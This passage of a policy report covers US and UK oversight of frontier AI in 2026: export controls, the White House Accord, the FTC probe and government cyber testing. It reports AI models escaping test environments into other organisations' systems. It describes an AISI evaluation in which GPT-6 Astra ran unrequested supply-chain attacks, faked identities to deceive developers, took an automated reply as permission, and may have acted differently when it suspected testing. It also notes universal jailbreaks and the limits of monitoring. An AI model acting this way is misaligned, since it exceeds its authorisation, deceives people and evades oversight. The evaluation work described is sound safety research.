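Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. When it announced the end of the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

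In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. Members asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and when members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, had not been required to sign off on the letter.

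According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because strong safeguards can still leave more risk than officials will accept, particularly on a model with such powerful hacking abilities. Only CAISI's assessment from before 12 June could show whether its testers recommended a shutdown or political officials went further than the evidence.

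### The limited release of GPT-5.6

A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic shut down its models. On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office had asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. The source said the offices intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

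OpenAI began the limited preview on Friday 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations received access. The government approved each one individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). This gave officials more control than the June order, which provided for trusted partners to be selected jointly.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

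OpenAI's tests put Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way of using a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But Altman said the company had been planning an open launch until the government made its request.

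CAISI ran more tests during the preview, while technical experts from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. The company announced a broad release late on Tuesday 7 July. The release took place on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

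A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI said it had received one from the government's leadership, according to Fortune (2026). The White House rejected the description. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

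The June order was voluntary, so the official had a point about the law. But OpenAI gave up its planned launch at the government's request and went ahead with a broad release only after officials had signalled that they were satisfied.

### Why a request carried weight

OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market with a single letter. In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

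The government is also a large customer, and it had already used that position against a supplier. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks broke down, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws (A&O Shearman, *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues*, 2026). Such a designation can force contractors to stop using a supplier's products in their government work, so the supplier can lose far more than its own federal contracts.

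Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one in March. On 27 August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless", and that the government had imposed it to retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that a supplier need not be hostile to count as a risk, and that limiting how the government may use a product can be enough (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, but the designation remained in force, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

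The designations arose from a dispute over contract terms, not from a model release. But in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to refuse a request about one model therefore had reason to worry about its other business with the government.

OpenAI was already cooperating with officials before 12 June, so fear of punishment probably does not fully explain its decision. It also had a commercial reason to help officials design a process that it would have to use again.

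### Whether this was licensing

Critics on both left and right concluded that the government had begun to license frontier models without admitting it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created it. Officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. He warns that an administration could abuse this power in secret, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but no public rules on trusted partners would have prevented it.

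Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks this "licensing system in disguise" may be worse. An agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons for its decisions and allow companies to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He also infers that companies that refuse government tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't show this, because Anthropic had let the government test the model's safeguards before release. Anthropic still lost the product three days after launch, which may worry developers more than the prospect of retaliation for refusing tests.

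Conner concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials need a way to respond quickly if they believe that the public can get around the safeguards on a powerful hacking model. However, even a justified decision could still amount to licensing, since a licensing authority can also make good decisions. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure requirements and review by the courts.

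A better argument against calling this a licensing system is that the government issued no general rule. Lutnick's letter covered one company's models, and the administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 without a licence, which a licensing system would not have allowed. But the lack of a general rule was also one of the critics' main complaints. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to everyone.

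"Licensing" is too strong a word for the events of June and July taken together. The restriction on Fable 5 worked more like a product recall, although it was legally an export licence requirement. The handling of GPT-5.6 came closer to the critics' description, because a developer held back a general release until officials were satisfied. That case is a precedent, but it would become a licensing system only if developers regularly waited for the same approval.

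It is unclear whether the government influenced later releases. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the White House presented its framework to developers (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased rollout does not prove that the government asked for one, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. There is no comparable public account of a request or a "green light" for Astra or for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This absence is only weak evidence that officials stayed out of the decisions, because under the unpublished framework a developer could go through the full 30-day review without the public hearing of it.

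## The White House Accord of September 2026 and its first deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump met the leaders of large American technology companies at the White House, and six of them joined him in signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it. The June order had invited developers to let the government test their models. Under the Accord, companies monitor their own models and bring in an outside auditor to check how well they do it.

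Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. By December the White House listed SpaceX as the signatory instead of xAI.

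Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord therefore lacks two companies that had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got out of control during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. The week before the meeting, OpenAI also disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, though it said they had accessed only public information (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI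 Over Consumer Risks*).

### The four layers

The Accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This would produce test results, activity logs and alerts, mostly for the company's own staff.
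2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Its findings go to the board committee.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside party independently assesses whether the controls work, and also reports to the board committee.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the auditors and from the staff who run the controls, and ensures that the company fixes what they find. The Accord does not require the committee to report to anyone.

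The government and the public are therefore not entitled to see any of these reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that people may have to take a company's word that it has passed its audit. The Accord also assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

The auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing its model. It has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer builds an alarm that goes off when an AI agent contacts any of 500 forbidden internet addresses. The auditor could confirm that the alarm works, even though the agent can still get out through an address that isn't on the list. Government testers would instead check what the model could break into. The term "evaluator" allows a company to commission such tests from an outside party, but none of the four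 layers requires it to.

The four layers also do not make release depend on the result of any evaluation. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes it, but the Accord does not say whether the model must stay off the market in the meantime.

The Accord addresses more risks than the June order. The order's benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), while the Accord also names biological and chemical threats. But it expects developers to monitor those threats themselves, and no government tester has to confirm the results.

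The Accord refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models" but sets no threshold, so it is not entirely clear which companies it is meant for. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that few companies train such models but many more deploy them. The firm also sees an antitrust risk in the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

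### The December deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On Thursday 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories to set some. CNA (2026) carried the White House's account, which gives two deadlines:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
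- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board committee is to meet and review compliance with the Accord.

Meeting these deadlines would mostly show that a company had set up the system, since a company can hire an auditor by signing a contract and there is no date for the first audit. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to audit against. If the auditor helped the company write the standards, it would then be judging its own work.

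The wording on the board committee is weaker than the rest. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor but said only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

The processes that the companies are to announce in December must monitor models' alignment "around critical areas", which the statement, as CNA quotes it, does not define. These areas could include biological and chemical threats, but the only purpose quoted is to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which would be a much narrower task than the Accord's first layer. If each company chooses its own critical areas, outsiders will struggle to compare the six processes. WilmerHale identified the same weakness in the 2023 testing commitment.

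A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Semafor still wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The dates help a little, because anyone can see whether a company has announced its process by the end of the year. It will be harder to check whether the company has hired an auditor, since the reported terms do not require it to name one.

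### Who could audit a frontier developer

The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for them to follow. The government does not choose or approve auditors, so each company can pick its own.

Research groups that already study frontier models are obvious candidates to audit the companies. One is METR, an independent organisation that both Anthropic and OpenAI have used to analyse security incidents involving their agents. But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that METR is also part of the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the industry. That is not an accusation of wrongdoing, but METR would be in an awkward position if it audited companies while regulators were asking it about their past incidents. A large accounting firm would know how to audit a company's controls, but it would need to hire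 people who can tell whether a monitoring system for AI agents works.

The government could assess frontier developers itself. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a frontier developer's policy framework, which relied on private assessors. The institute noted that this profession would have to be built from scratch. With only about five frontier developers to assess, it thought a government-run system could be faster and more independent. Some states are building up private auditing anyway. Illinois has made safety audits legally required, and California is creating a process to validate auditors.

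The main threat to a private auditor's independence is that the company it audits pays it and can replace it with a more lenient one. American law already addresses this problem in financial auditing by requiring a committee of independent directors at a listed company to hire and pay the auditor, and by barring the auditor from selling the company many kinds of consulting. The Accord's board committee could also hire and pay the auditor, but the text does not specify who does.

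An auditor also needs access to more than the finished product, because the first layer applies during training. Many of the incidents that alarmed officials involved unreleased models in tests. To find out whether a company's controls would have caught them, an auditor would need logs of what the agents did, the alerts that went off and a record of how staff responded.

An auditor would also need to speak to staff in private. On the day of the roundtable, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. An auditor who read only the final test results could easily have missed the employees' concerns.

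A company could provide this access through embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Amodei proposed them in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and raise a concern before the company finished it, whereas a periodic auditor might learn of the problem months later. But evaluators who work with a developer's staff every day, and depend on the developer for access, may come to share its view of the risks. Much would depend on who chose the evaluators and whether they could publish their findings or report them to the government.

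The two pledges are separate from the Accord, and the other four signatories do not have to accept an embedded evaluator. Anthropic or OpenAI could try to count one as its third layer, since the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator".

### The Super Intelligence Force

After the roundtable Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On Sunday 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" instead (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Four officials lead it:

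- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

The Force coordinates federal policy on AI and has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's January deadline.

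The Force's powers were unclear at the start, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) noted. Within a week, it responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all AI companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. This goes further than the Accord, which does not require companies to report anything to the government. But because the Force's powers are undefined, it may have no legal means of punishing a company that doesn't report.

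The Force is also studying whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for harm, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

### The FTC investigation

On 30 September, the day after the Accord, the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers. The investigation began earlier in the year, so a breach of the Accord cannot have prompted it.

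On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It sought documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic, which filed publicly to sell shares that day, warned investors that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change its models' design. By early November the FTC had not announced legal action against either company.

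Ferguson has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He also said that logs of the incidents showed the systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. If he is right, companies will find it harder to blame such harm on unpredictable behavior by their systems.

### Whether the FTC could enforce the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", implicitly conceding that nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. But the FTC can act against deception, and it has long done so when companies broke promises in their privacy policies. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

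A public promise about safety could meet that test. The Accord links safe development to customer trust, and a business choosing between two AI agents might well care whether an outsider has checked their controls. Some states already treat AI safety claims this way. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT.

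The FTC could most easily make a case against a company that stated something false, such as that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place. A case would be much harder to make if the company had merely done a poor job, because most of the Accord's wording is too vague for a claim of compliance to be disproved. A developer can call almost any set of controls "robust", and one that only promised to "aim" for a board meeting has not clearly broken its word if the meeting never happens. It would also be difficult to accuse a company of deception after it had openly announced it was leaving the Accord. The FTC could therefore act against lies about compliance, but it probably could not make a company comply.

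The FTC would also have to be willing to sue. Ferguson would be suing companies over an agreement that the president had presented as a success, while helping to lead the body that works with those companies to implement it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But state attorneys general can sue under their own laws without the FTC's permission.

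The Accord does not give officials the auditors' reports, but the government could get some of them through the FTC's investigation. The FTC can demand documents about a company's safeguards, and an audit report would be a natural one to request. That possibility could tempt companies to ask their auditors to put less in writing.

### The argument over self-policing

Trump mainly argues that outsiders cannot easily examine these systems. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said that law enforcement would catch people who misuse AI. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Ferguson is also concerned that large developers could use safety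 fears to lobby for rules that protect them from smaller rivals.

This argument has some merit, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and technical rules quickly become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had already been "rendered obsolete". Companies have also shown some restraint without a law. OpenAI, for example, delayed a new model over safety concerns in the week of the roundtable.

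But if models are too complex for outsiders to examine, the Accord's external auditors will not be able to do their job either. Rules also do not have to be technical. National Law Review suggests that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent testing could outlast a rule on how to build a model. Congress could impose the Accord's four layers as duties of this kind and leave the technical details to the companies and their auditors.

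Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects that the Accord leaves the developers' incentives unchanged. In his view, only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. The reported emails from OpenAI support him. The company already had employees who raised concerns, and it overrode them. A board committee that hears from such employees directly might have prevented the company from overriding them, but directors also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late.

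Two of the signatories want more than the Accord provides. Amodei called it only "a start" on the day he signed. On 30 November he and Altman separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails, citing their own companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Those decisions show that a company can police itself, but it may still want its rivals to face the same rules, since a company that pauses alone can lose customers to one that doesn't.

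The Accord says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump still opposes federal legislation, but the November midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will take control in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need Republican support to turn the Accord into law.

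## Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

The Accord lets each company choose who checks its controls. Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test frontier models directly. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), matching the administration's new term for AI.

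According to AISI's blog, the two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. Two years later AISI was still publishing results on the newest models, while the American centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Legal basis, money and access

Neither government passed a law to create its testing body, and neither body can make a developer hand over a model. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with five developers. AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Developers let both bodies test models before launch, but a developer could end the arrangement after an unwelcome result.

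Neither body has a founding law, so politicians can also reshape both easily. Both used to have "Safety" in their names, and the American one has since changed its name twice.

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a news agency report of November 2026. That implies roughly $80 million for AISI. AP calls the US centre "tiny" and reports that staff have left. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had announced an office in San Francisco. Skilled staff matter more to this work than spending on computing. AISI's hardest simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, while a successful attack on it by an AI model typically costs a few hundred dollars.

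AISI tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and studies how well safeguards hold up. In December 2025 it published the first of a regular series of public reports on its findings, which DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, but they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. DSIT said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

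### Leadership and publication at the US centre

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISI, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months. In November AP found that the centre still had no permanent director and the head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in.

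Shortly after Trump signed the June order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The White House also told the centre to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing models and working with other agencies.

The White House said the agencies had finished the framework by August. That month, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports, and it had still not resumed in November. Work on the framework therefore doesn't fully explain the halt, unless officials also count running it as putting the order into effect.

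Some of the centre's findings reached the public through Britain. In July AISI published a joint preliminary assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Because that finding reflected well on American developers, its publication doesn't show whether officials would have allowed an unfavourable one. NIST also continued some public work on evaluation, unveiling a platform on 27 July with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

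On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

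Two former officials gave AP a similar account in November, saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP does not name the office, so this may be the same arrangement. Because the centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department, outsiders would struggle to tell who had decided to hold back a finding.

### The NSA's classified benchmark

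Under the June order, the Director of the NSA decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. CAISI's job includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to the 2025 Investing News Network article *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI runs unclassified cyber tests, covers biological and chemical risks, assesses foreign models and deals with developers.

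The two agencies' work overlaps on cyber capability. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI. However, CAISI later tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and CNA described it in October as having a role in the new framework. The administration thus seems to have kept CAISI's tests and added the NSA's benchmark, so a developer could face two government cyber tests and never learn what one of them contained.

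The NSA knows how hostile states attack computer networks and which weaknesses they look for, so it can judge whether a model would add to what they can already do. But it can't easily share its findings. As a civilian agency, CAISI could publish results for other researchers to use, and analysts doubted that this would continue if security agencies took more control. The administration has not published the NSA's tasks, threshold or scores, so outsiders can't compare them with AISI's results. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it relevant expertise but a possible interest in using the models it assesses.

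Britain has a similar intelligence agency, GCHQ, but gives it a different role in testing. AISI runs the tests and publishes the findings. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises AISI on the design of its simulated networks and tells British organisations how to respond to the results.

### How a government cyber test works

In one of AISI's two main kinds of cyber test, called "capture the flag", the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of information. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

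Each of these tasks tests a specific skill, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with vulnerabilities for the model to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

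To complete the range, a model has to reach the end of the 32-step chain and extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, which testers use to measure partial progress. AISI also reports the average number of steps a model completes. A model can therefore complete most of the steps on average and still fail to finish the range in most of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April.

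AISI published these results in spring 2026:

- **April:** Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, with 16.
- **May:** A newer checkpoint, or snapshot, of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second range that no model had solved before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed this range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

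The version of a model that testers receive can greatly affect the result. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger April version, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners received the stronger one. AISI's first published score probably understated what those partners could do with the model. This supports the White House framework's reported preference for testing models as close as possible to release.

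In all these runs, AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's posts on these results don't list any disabled safeguards, but AISI's *Incident Report* of 2026 says it generally tests cyber capabilities with some safety filters off. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

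### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

The range tests measure whether a model can attack a network when a tester tells it to. In September AISI published an alignment evaluation of whether models would attack targets outside their instructions. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release by giving it a security task with a limited scope inside a simulation.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack on simulated software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and argued against accurate security reviews in public posts within the simulation.

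Unclear instructions might have explained some of this, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Even with the clearer instructions, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, without granting or refusing permission. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have stopped some of the attacks by refusing permission.

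AISI did these runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The classifiers normally block this kind of activity, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a successful attack. But classifiers can stop an attack without making the model less likely to attempt one. AISI thought developers might also need to isolate and monitor the model, but warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve.

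AISI's main doubt was whether Astra had noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI still considered it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents involving other models.

A tester who checked only whether Astra had finished its assigned task could have missed the attacks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, told AP that an agent booking a flight can likewise make a serious mistake along the way even if the final booking looks correct. AP found that testers still have no standard process for checking how safely agents act in the real world.

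Early access allowed AISI to study Astra before release. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model, so the first customers did not have the published results.

### A hardened network

The Last Ones had become too easy to show what the newest models could do against stronger defences, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Traffic inside the company's network is encrypted or signed, and its computers have automated protection. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the designers planted no route to the target and that an NCSC review found no complete route. AISI had not expected any public model to solve the range in 2026.

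In the British cybersecurity simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The time of just over five hours in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* is from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

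These results, too, depended on favourable conditions. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. The models started with access to the network but had no login details or internet connection. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

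AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. If Sol had the same access, its failure is still good evidence that the Astra models are much more capable. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results neither prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

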